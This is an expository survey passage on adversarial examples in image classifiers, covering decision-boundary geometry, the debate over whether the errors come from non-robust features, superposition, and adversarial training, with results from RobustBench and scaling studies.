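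This classifier's boundary would be easy to tilt. Suppose each weight on the right is 1. Adding 10 to half of these weights and subtracting 10 from the rest leaves the score of every image in the task unchanged, because all the pixels on the right have the same value. But the attacker can now reach the boundary by changing each of those pixels by 0.05, a tenth of the change needed before.

Tilting convincingly explains how a linear classifier can be both accurate and fragile. It's less clear how much it explains in deep networks, whose boundaries bend. Tanay and Griffin call their drawing a severe oversimplification and point out that the changes needed to fool linear classifiers on MNIST are far more visible than those needed to fool deep networks on ImageNet.

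### Errors on and off the data manifold

In the drawing, the attacker moves off the horizontal line, so the errors lie off the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that high-dimensional inputs give the attacker many directions off the manifold. They call this number the codimension, which is the dimension of the input space minus that of the data manifold. A curve in three-dimensional space has a codimension of 2. If the photographs of a class formed a 20-dimensional manifold in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space, the codimension would be 3,052.

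A classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold to withstand every change of up to ε. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, but all the training data lie on the manifold. A classifier can therefore label the manifold perfectly and still be wrong in much of the tube.

Whether the data lie exactly on a manifold affects how far the error rate, μ(E), can explain nearby errors. If they do, errors off the manifold have probability zero and add nothing to μ(E), so the error rate could be zero even if every input had an error close by. Errors on the manifold may be rare, but a large enough test set would include some.

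The two-spheres study found errors on the manifold, but each sphere had 499 dimensions in a space of 500, leaving only one direction off the manifold. The study therefore provides little evidence about data with a high codimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that Stutz, Hein and Schiele also found on-manifold errors for such data in 2019. Attackers can therefore find errors both on and off the manifold.

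Even with the manifold fixed, the most robust boundary depends on the norm used to measure the attacker's changes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call this boundary the decision axis, the set of points equally far from the two nearest classes under that norm. For two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, the decision axis under l2 is a third sphere halfway between them, 0.15 from each.

Under l-infinity, the decision axis has a different shape. In 500 dimensions, their formula puts it at an l2 distance of only 0.033 from the inner sphere at some points, and this gap shrinks as dimensions are added. A classifier that is as robust as possible under l-infinity is therefore easy to fool with small l2 changes near those points.

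Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain test results for the MNIST network that Mądry and others trained against l-infinity changes. Its accuracy fell to 35% under l2 attacks and to zero under attacks that limit the number of changed pixels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the network learned exactly the kind of boundary it was trained to learn, whereas other researchers had called the results overfitting to one norm.

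### The images that a network confidently labels "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues study all the images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, including images far from the data. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it for "cat", they start with an image of random static and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat". They reset any pixel that leaves the valid range to the nearest limit, and stop when the probability passes 90%.

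They then estimate how many dimensions these samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their main directions of variation:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and in no others, the ratio is 10. If the variances in three directions are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. This measure gives only a lower bound for large sets like these.

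| Model | Dimensions of the input space | Participation ratio, model's set | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

On the second measure, the CIFAR-10 network's set has at least 500 dimensions, while photographs have about 20. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so its set contains the images that score highly for a given text. The set for a string of random letters was about as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Images sampled from these sets look like static, both for ordinary networks and for CLIP.

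Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set must pass close to almost any image, including photographs of other things. To show why, they model the set as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a D-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term adds 1/6 for every direction in which the ellipsoid has no width. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. When the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions, their simulation gave about 50.

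This is a large reduction, but it corresponds to a distance of about 7, compared with about 23 for the small ellipsoid. For an ordinary network, Paiton and colleagues found errors within 0.25 of 98% of CIFAR-10 test images. The ellipsoid model therefore shows that dimension can matter, but its distances are far too large to explain how close these errors are.

### Does a smaller set make a network robust?

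If the size of this set causes adversarial examples, robust networks should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defended networks with AutoAttack. The dimension of the set fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. The smaller sets were also farther from random static, and distances measured from photographs were similar. A group of ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

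Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. On the second measure they had about 150, compared with 24 for photographs. These are averages over ten classes. One network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% had participation ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and its samples for these classes looked like the animals. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and none of the samples were recognisable.

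Part of the link between dimension and distance comes from the sampling method, because the measured dimension depends on how far each sample had to move from its starting point. A million images of pure static have a participation ratio of about 3,063. An ordinary network needs only a small change to label static "cat" with 90% confidence, so its samples remain mostly static and have a similarly high dimension. A robust network needs much larger changes, which can replace the static with patterns that many samples share.

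The 90% threshold is also a problem because robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident in their correct answers on CIFAR-10, while ordinary ones often reach 95%. Halving all of an ordinary network's scores would leave its labels and robust accuracy unchanged, but fewer images would pass the threshold, so its measured dimension could change. Some of the difference in measured dimension between ordinary and robust networks may therefore reflect a difference in confidence.

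The comparison with photographs is uneven too, because it compares everything a network would call a cat with only the pictures people have taken. People would also recognise a cat under faint static, which can vary in all 3,072 directions, so the images they would call a cat can vary in all of those directions as well.

A correlation cannot show whether a smaller set makes a network robust or robust training makes the set smaller. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, which could produce both the robustness and the smaller set. Salvatore and colleagues point out that none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its set. Training a network only to reduce that dimension, without showing it any adversarial examples, and then attacking it would test their explanation much better.

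## Whether adversarial examples are mistakes or use of real patterns

The shape of the decision boundary shows where a network's errors lie, but not why training leaves them so close to ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks learn faint patterns that predict the label, and that attackers succeed by changing these patterns to indicate a different label. On this account, when a network labels a slightly altered dog "cat", the image contains evidence for "cat" that people don't see.

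### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, their definitions amount to this:

- **Useful feature:** the average of y·φ(x) is above zero, so φ tends to have the same sign as the label.
- **Robust feature:** the average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed every input, within the budget, to make y·φ as low as possible.
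- **Useful, non-robust feature:** the average is above zero on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can push it below zero.

Suppose an input consists of two measurements, u and v, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The value of u is +1 or −1 and matches the label y 90% of the time. The average of y·u is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the attacker can only lower it to 0.7. The value of v is always 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. Scaling v to a variance of 1 gives the feature φ = 100v. The average of y·φ is 1, but the attacker can change φ by up to 10, which can lower the average to −9.

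A classifier that uses only u gets 90% of inputs right. One that uses only v gets all of them right, but the attacker can make it misclassify every one. A developer who trains for accuracy alone will get the classifier that uses v.

The data hardly vary along v, so a change that is tiny by the attacker's measure is huge compared with the difference between the classes. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution. They show that if the total variance is fixed, the usual classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

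The definition also covers cases that don't fit the idea of a real but fragile pattern. In the drawing of a tilted boundary, all the data lay on the line x₂ = 0, so x₁ + 10x₂ predicted the label just as well as x₁. That makes x₁ + 10x₂ a useful, non-robust feature, even though its fragile part, 10x₂, carries no information about the label. Gabriel Goh raised this kind of case in a published exchange about the paper. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that their definitions allow it but argue that their experiments rule it out.

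### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment trains a network on images that a person would consider mislabelled. For CIFAR-10, it has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the usual training images.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class on the list, so that every bird gets "cat" and every deer gets "dog".
3. Use PGD to change the image until the network gives it the target label, with an l2 budget of 0.5.
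4. Attach the target label to the altered image.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their true labels.

A change of 0.5 alters each colour value by about two of its 256 levels, so the images look the same. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, allowing a change of up to 3.

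| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results surprised people because every image in the next-class training set looks mislabelled. A person who learned from it would call every bird a cat and get every test image wrong. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, but the new network scored 43.7%. Only the small changes PGD made linked the training images to the right classes, so those changes must contain something that also distinguishes ordinary cats from ordinary birds. If PGD had exploited only a quirk of the original network, learning that quirk would not have helped the new network on the test.

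The new network could also have learned from the visible shapes, which matched the wrong labels perfectly. It gave the next-class label to only 16.2% of test images, so it relied more on the faint changes. When Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network to make the changes, a network trained on the resulting images gave the next-class label to 65.5% of test images and the true label to only 5.8%.

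The random-label version gives higher accuracy but is weaker evidence because, as Goh pointed out, PGD may also change robust features slightly. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and PGD can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially unrelated to the label, but PGD raises it by 0.1 when the target is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 when the target is "dog". A network could learn from this slight difference. With next-class labels, a change of 0.1 is too small to outweigh the feature's strong association with the wrong label.

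### Removing the fragile patterns

If fragile patterns cause the vulnerability, an ordinary network trained on images without them should be robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not delete these patterns directly, so they built new images containing mainly the patterns that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and changed it by gradient descent until the adversarially trained network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for it as for the training image. They gave the new image the training image's label. They then trained an ordinary network on the new images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

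| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training therefore produced a partly robust network once the images had changed, so the training method alone cannot be responsible for the vulnerability. But the network still lacks much of the robustness that adversarial training gives. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel. Adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 61.6%, while ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave only 2.0%. They found that the rebuilt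 images still contained non-robust features.

### Premises and objections

The experiments support an argument with three premises, each of which has drawn an objection.

- **Ordinary images contain fragile patterns that predict the label.** Eric Wallace objected that the new network may just be copying the original one, since the attack's target labels reveal how that network works. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can have a different architecture, so it isn't copying weights. What it copies must be features, and features that were useless on ordinary images would have left it unable to classify them. This seems a good answer, because the objection explains how the new network learned the patterns without showing that the patterns are spurious.
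- **Training for accuracy makes networks use these patterns.** The data may contain a pattern that a given network never learns, and Engstrom and colleagues accept that some patterns may be learnable only by certain architectures. How strongly networks prefer fragile patterns to visible ones also varies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the next-class experiment with changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel. His new network gave the true label to 23.7% of test images and the next-class label to 40.4%, so it relied more on the visible shapes.
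- **Attackers succeed by reversing these patterns.** Attackers may also succeed in other ways, as Nakkiran went on to show.

If all three premises hold for at least some attacks, removing a network's flaws will not make it robust as long as it still uses fragile patterns. The argument doesn't show that every adversarial example comes from such a pattern.

### Errors that teach nothing

Nakkiran built adversarial examples without useful patterns. He trained a target network and ten others of the same type, each from a different random start. His attack changes an image so that the target network gives the wrong label while the other ten still give the right one. At each step it follows the sum of two gradients, one that lowers the target network's loss for the wrong label and one that lowers the ten networks' average loss for the correct label. He then tested the images on a newly trained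 network and repeated the next-class experiment with them.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Fools a fresh network | After retraining: true label | After retraining: next-class label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

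Nakkiran's attack fools the target network almost as often as PGD does, but the images hardly ever fool another network. Networks retrained on them learned the shifted labels and nothing about the true classes. Each image therefore has errors nearby that are specific to one network. This doesn't show that an ordinary attack would find them, because his method deliberately strengthens the evidence for the correct label. His l2 budget of 2.5 was also five times that of Ilyas and colleagues.

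Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can appear when the data have no fragile patterns. Each image in his task is entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in every pixel, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. With pixel values of −1 for black and +1 for white, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on almost every test image.

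The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data. It became fragile while fitting the wrong labels, much as one unusual circle tilted the boundary in Tanay and Griffin's drawing. Better labels or stopping training earlier can correct this kind of error, but neither would help if the network relied on v in the earlier example.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never ruled out adversarial examples being bugs. They argue that fixing bugs is not enough, and Nakkiran's examples don't contradict this. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, goes further and says that even the initial sceptics could not refute the experiments and ended up replicating and extending them. That is fair for the PGD results, which Nakkiran reproduced. But many readers had taken the original title to make the stronger claim that adversarial examples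 are features and not bugs, and his other results refute that claim.

### Why the same image fools several networks

Adversarial examples may transfer between networks because the networks rely on the same patterns. Two networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data are likely to learn many patterns in common, so a change that reverses one of those patterns affects both. This would explain why, in 2013, changes made for one network fooled another that had seen none of the same training images.

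Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that reached the highest accuracy on ordinary test images after this training were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. Five architectures is a small sample, and some might be better at learning in general. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, since they don't transfer to other models and models learn nothing from training on them.

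If adversarial examples are merely errors, we should expect two networks to share them only if something makes both err on the same inputs. The cause could be patterns that both networks learned, a shared architecture, or a shared mistake in the labels.

### How many of each kind an attack finds

Since both kinds of adversarial example exist, Crawford and colleagues tried to count them. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ran each successful image through four copies of the network that differed only in their random start. They measured how far the copies' average output moved from the original image to the altered one, then divided this by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies' output changed about as much as it would between a real dog and a real cat. If the score is near 0, their output hardly changed, so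 the attack exploited a weakness of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

With the smallest budgets, a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited bugs, so the errors nearest to an image are often bugs. Beyond a certain budget, most successful attacks altered features that all the copies used, so an attacker with more room mostly finds errors that other networks share. An adversarially trained network was well protected against bugs, and attackers needed a budget of about 32 grey levels per pixel to alter its features enough to cause an error.

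The two kinds also behaved differently when Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary PGD examples, made with changes of up to 16 grey levels, kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label.

The score counts any change that affects all the copies as a change to a real feature, even if the copies are all making the same mistake. We therefore can't use it to show that real features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds probably form a continuous range, and that the method may fail where separately trained networks differ greatly.

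### Features that share directions inside a network

Recent work attributes the fragility to how a network stores its features. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, and a feature may correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but a network can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This usually works because few features are active in any one image, but an active feature also slightly raises or lowers the values of features whose directions overlap with its own.

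An attacker can add up these slight effects. Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 400 other features. Raising each of those features by 0.05 raises "cat" by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2, though the image looks no more like a cat. Raising "cat" itself by 0.05 would add only 0.05.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this on a task where the true label is always known. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network has to pass these amounts through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. After each attack, the researchers recomputed the totals and counted the attack as a success only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one, so every success is a definite error.

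When the layer had as many numbers as classes, 1,000 attacks found no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell as more classes had to share the same space. This is good evidence that superposition is enough to cause errors. The researchers also predicted the best attack from the overlaps, and PGD's changes matched the prediction with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is less informative than it looks, because the network is linear and the prediction is the gradient of the gap between two scores, which PGD roughly follows anyway.

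How often attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on how the classes were related in the data. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the classes were related in a fixed circular order, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Networks can therefore share errors because the data lead them to arrange their features in the same way, even if each feature is robust by itself.

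Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches, and trained them on CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps between class directions in that layer to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't targeting. When the layer held two numbers, the predictions and results had a correlation of 0.89, but the networks classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten numbers, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate networks, though features in earlier layers may also overlap. The researchers say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

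Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may even be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers, vulnerability mostly rose with the amount of superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active features. The autoencoders were more accurate for robust networks, which is consistent with those networks having less superposition. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images attacked with PGD, but only to 128 for images changed by a single gradient step.

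These measurements are indirect. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet adjust superposition in a full-sized network and measure the effect on its robustness. Adversarial training may therefore make networks both more robust and easier to rebuild for some reason other than superposition.

They also offer an explanation of the next-class experiment. An altered bird image activates a mixture of features that the original network really uses to recognise cats, and a new network trained on that image can learn them. Both sides would then be partly right, because the features are real but the original network is wrong to treat them as present in the image. Whether a feature is fragile would depend on how the network stores it, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define fragility by the data and the attacker's budget.

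### What people see

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people decide both what the correct label is and which changes count as small. The altered images look almost the same as the originals, so Ilyas and colleagues infer that people cannot use the fragile patterns. This inference is reasonable for a change of two grey levels, but it is not a measurement of people's answers.

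People gave different labels to many of the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered. But the researchers designed those much larger changes to alter what people see, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes designed to fool a network.

Testing people on a network's adversarial examples requires a control, since any change may make a picture harder to recognise. Viewers could choose between "dog" and "cat" for a picture of a dog altered towards "cat", and for the same picture with an equally large change unrelated to cats. If only the first change made them choose "cat" more often, they would be responding to the pattern itself. People and networks would then differ only in how strongly they respond to it.

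### Wrong by the label, right by the pattern

The two accounts are less opposed than the papers' titles suggest, because an input can be in the error set even if the classifier labelled it using a pattern that predicts well on ordinary data. In the earlier example, suppose the true label is +1 and an attacker moves v from 0.01 to −0.02. The classifier that uses v now wrongly outputs −1, although its rule is right on every unaltered input.

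This classifier has zero test error even though every input is only 0.01 from an error. Adding noise reveals how close the errors are. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 on v, the classifier gets 46% of noisy copies wrong, and the formula used by Ford and colleagues gives the correct distance of −0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.46), or about 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues accept the link between noise and nearby errors but object that it doesn't explain why networks are so sensitive to noise. Fragile patterns could explain that sensitivity.

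The accounts do make different predictions if each claims to be the whole story:

| Test | Errors are flaws of individual networks | Errors come from useful, fragile patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new network on next-class adversarial examples | It cannot classify ordinary images | It can | It can with PGD examples, but not with Nakkiran's |
| Show the examples to another network | They should rarely fool it | They should often fool it | PGD examples often do, Nakkiran's rarely |
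| Remove wrong labels and overfitting | The errors should recede | The errors should remain | They recede in the black-and-white task |
| Stop the network from using fragile patterns | Accuracy should hold or improve | Accuracy should fall on similar data | It usually falls |

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, provide new evidence on the last test. They first repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images, with changes of up to 4 grey levels. The new network scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. They chose the target labels at random, so slight changes to robust features may have contributed to these scores.

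They then trained networks adversarially to discourage them from using fragile patterns. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 2 to 12 percentage points; on the tissue slides, it fell from 88.55% to 76.08%. The feature account predicts this loss, but superposition also predicts it, because a network that must keep its features from overlapping can represent fewer of them.

When Mouton and colleagues blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network became more accurate than the ordinary one on four of the five collections. On the tissue slides, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped to 24.89%, compared with 45.78% for the adversarially trained network. The patterns that had helped the ordinary network were thus reliable only on images much like its training images.

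Fragile patterns may also mislead a network on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones and attributes the difference to non-robust features. If that is correct, some normal test errors have the same cause as the errors attackers find.

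## What happens when developers train on the errors an attacker would find

If adversarial examples are errors, a developer should be able to reduce them by searching for them during training and teaching the classifier their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small scale in 2013. The method, now called adversarial training, is the most widely studied defence. The errors that remain after it show which parts of the error set are hard to correct.

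### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the lowest average loss on the training images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* replaces each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over w the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to an image x with label y, and one set of weights has to serve for all the images. If the loss inside the brackets were low enough for an image, the network would have no error within ε of it. In practice, training alternates between the two problems:

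1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it is now. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and others took seven steps of 2 grey levels, with a budget of 8 grey levels per pixel.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.
5. Go back to step 1. The new weights have different errors, so the attack has to start afresh each time.

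Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies treating them as fixed if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When the network was trained on images made with a single gradient-sign step and a large budget, it learned to handle the narrow range of images this step produces, but PGD still found errors. The network also has to be large. The smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples, even though they could learn the task from ordinary images.

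### Robust accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The first CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD had altered them. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. An ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell to 6.4% after a single gradient-sign step.

These results are on test images, so the corrections carried over to images the network had never seen. This gain would be hard to explain if each error were an isolated accident near one image.

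RobustBench tracks the progress of CIFAR-10 networks in resisting attacks. The figures below are for changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel, or very slightly less for the 2019 entry. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced a network.

| Training | Year | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | None | 94.78% | 0% |
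| PGD training (Mądry and others) | 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Clean loss plus a penalty (Zhang and others) | 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Larger network | 2020 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Same size, newer image generator | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Still larger network | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network in the last row was still the best on the list in April 2026, and no network on the list dates from after 2024. The list includes only networks that developers submit, so a better one may exist.

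MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a finished network to remove small variations in its internal values, seemed to improve on the 2024 record holder. When its developers added it to that network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack, which replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's figure. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figure on RobustBench also fell, from 44.78% to 42.25%. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from hiding the gradient, as with thermometer encoding.

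On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4 grey levels, MeanSparse claimed to raise the best leaderboard accuracy under attack in 2024 from 59.56% to 59.64%. That gain is too small to trust after the CIFAR results.

### Lower accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and the earlier example with the measurements u and v shows why. In that example, u matched the label 90% of the time, while v always matched it but was only 0.01 in size. Suppose a linear classifier computes au + bv. Each unit of b adds 0.01 to the score for the correct label, but an attacker who can change v by 0.1 can subtract 0.1 from it for the same unit. Adversarial training therefore pushes b to zero, leaving a classifier that uses only u and is 90% accurate on clean inputs.

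Tsipras and others used an example of this kind in 2019 to argue that some tasks force a choice between accuracy and robustness. In the same year, Zhang and others proposed a loss that lets the developer set the balance:

loss on the clean image + β × (largest change in the network's output within the budget)

A larger β makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. On the leaderboard, their network is 2.2 points less accurate on clean images than Mądry and others' network, which has the same architecture, but 9 points more accurate under attack.

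Papers on robust networks rarely include the score an ordinary network would have gotten. Bunzel (2026) looked up this score for the networks on RobustBench. The table in *VanillaBench* covers only those with a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture.

| Data | Budget | Networks | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in l2 norm | 9 | 4.0 points |
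| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels per pixel | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet | 4 grey levels per pixel | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 grey levels per pixel | 10 | 14.0 points |

The true drop in clean accuracy is probably larger, because many of the robust networks had extra training images that the ordinary ones lacked, and the ImageNet comparison sometimes uses accuracies from an older training recipe. On the other hand, these averages include networks from as early as 2018, so they may overstate the drop for newer ones. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack. A robust one, trained with 20 million synthetic images, classifies 92.44% correctly when clean and 67.31% under attack. Losing 2.3 points of clean accuracy to gain 67 points under attack seems worthwhile only if someone is likely to attack the system.

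### Why robustness takes more data

An idealised example shows how a classifier can be trained on enough data to be accurate but not robust. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. In the first class, each coordinate has a mean of +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The second class is the same except that the sign of every mean is reversed. The developer reverses the signs of the labelled examples from the second class, averages them with those from the first, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

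Trained on one example, the classifier is wrong on only about 1 new input in 20,000, because it combines 10,000 weak clues. But its weights are mostly noise from that example. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can use every weight, including the noisy ones, to cause an error almost every time. If the developer averages ten examples, the weights are less noisy, and the same attack causes an error on only about 0.4% of inputs.

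Schmidt and others proved in 2018 that, with any learning method, a classifier for data of this kind needs more training examples to be robust than to be accurate, and that the gap grows with the number of dimensions. The vulnerable classifier here has made an ordinary statistical error, which more data would correct.

More training data also improved both clean and robust accuracy on real images. RobustBench lists two versions of one large network from a 2020 study. The version trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images had a clean accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.14%. The version trained with extra images had 91.10% and 65.87%, so at least part of the trade-off came from a shortage of examples. Developers then used image generators to produce more, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits 50 million additional images with continuing the series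 of CIFAR-10 records.

### How far more computing would go

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes, on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic images, it is:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + L₀

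N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L₀ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The fit implies that the network and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computing, the developer should use a network about nine times as large and about eleven times as many images. Earlier developers had made their networks too large for the data. A network with less than a third as many weights as the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computing, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

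The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, roughly what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people on the same images. They calculate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Part of this computation comes from running the attack inside the training loop, since a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. Their own largest runs used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of hundreds of millions. I would trust it as evidence that reaching human-level accuracy through scale alone would take an enormous amount of computation, but much less as an estimate of where accuracy levels off.

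AutoAttack fooled the researchers' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label the altered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. The labellers could not make out a clear object in some of these. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as rejecting the label "horse" for a picture that no longer looked like one.

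An invalid image isn't clearly in the error set, because its true label has changed or disappeared. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. They make up just over a quarter of the failures, and the other 1,902 failures are still errors by any of the usual definitions.

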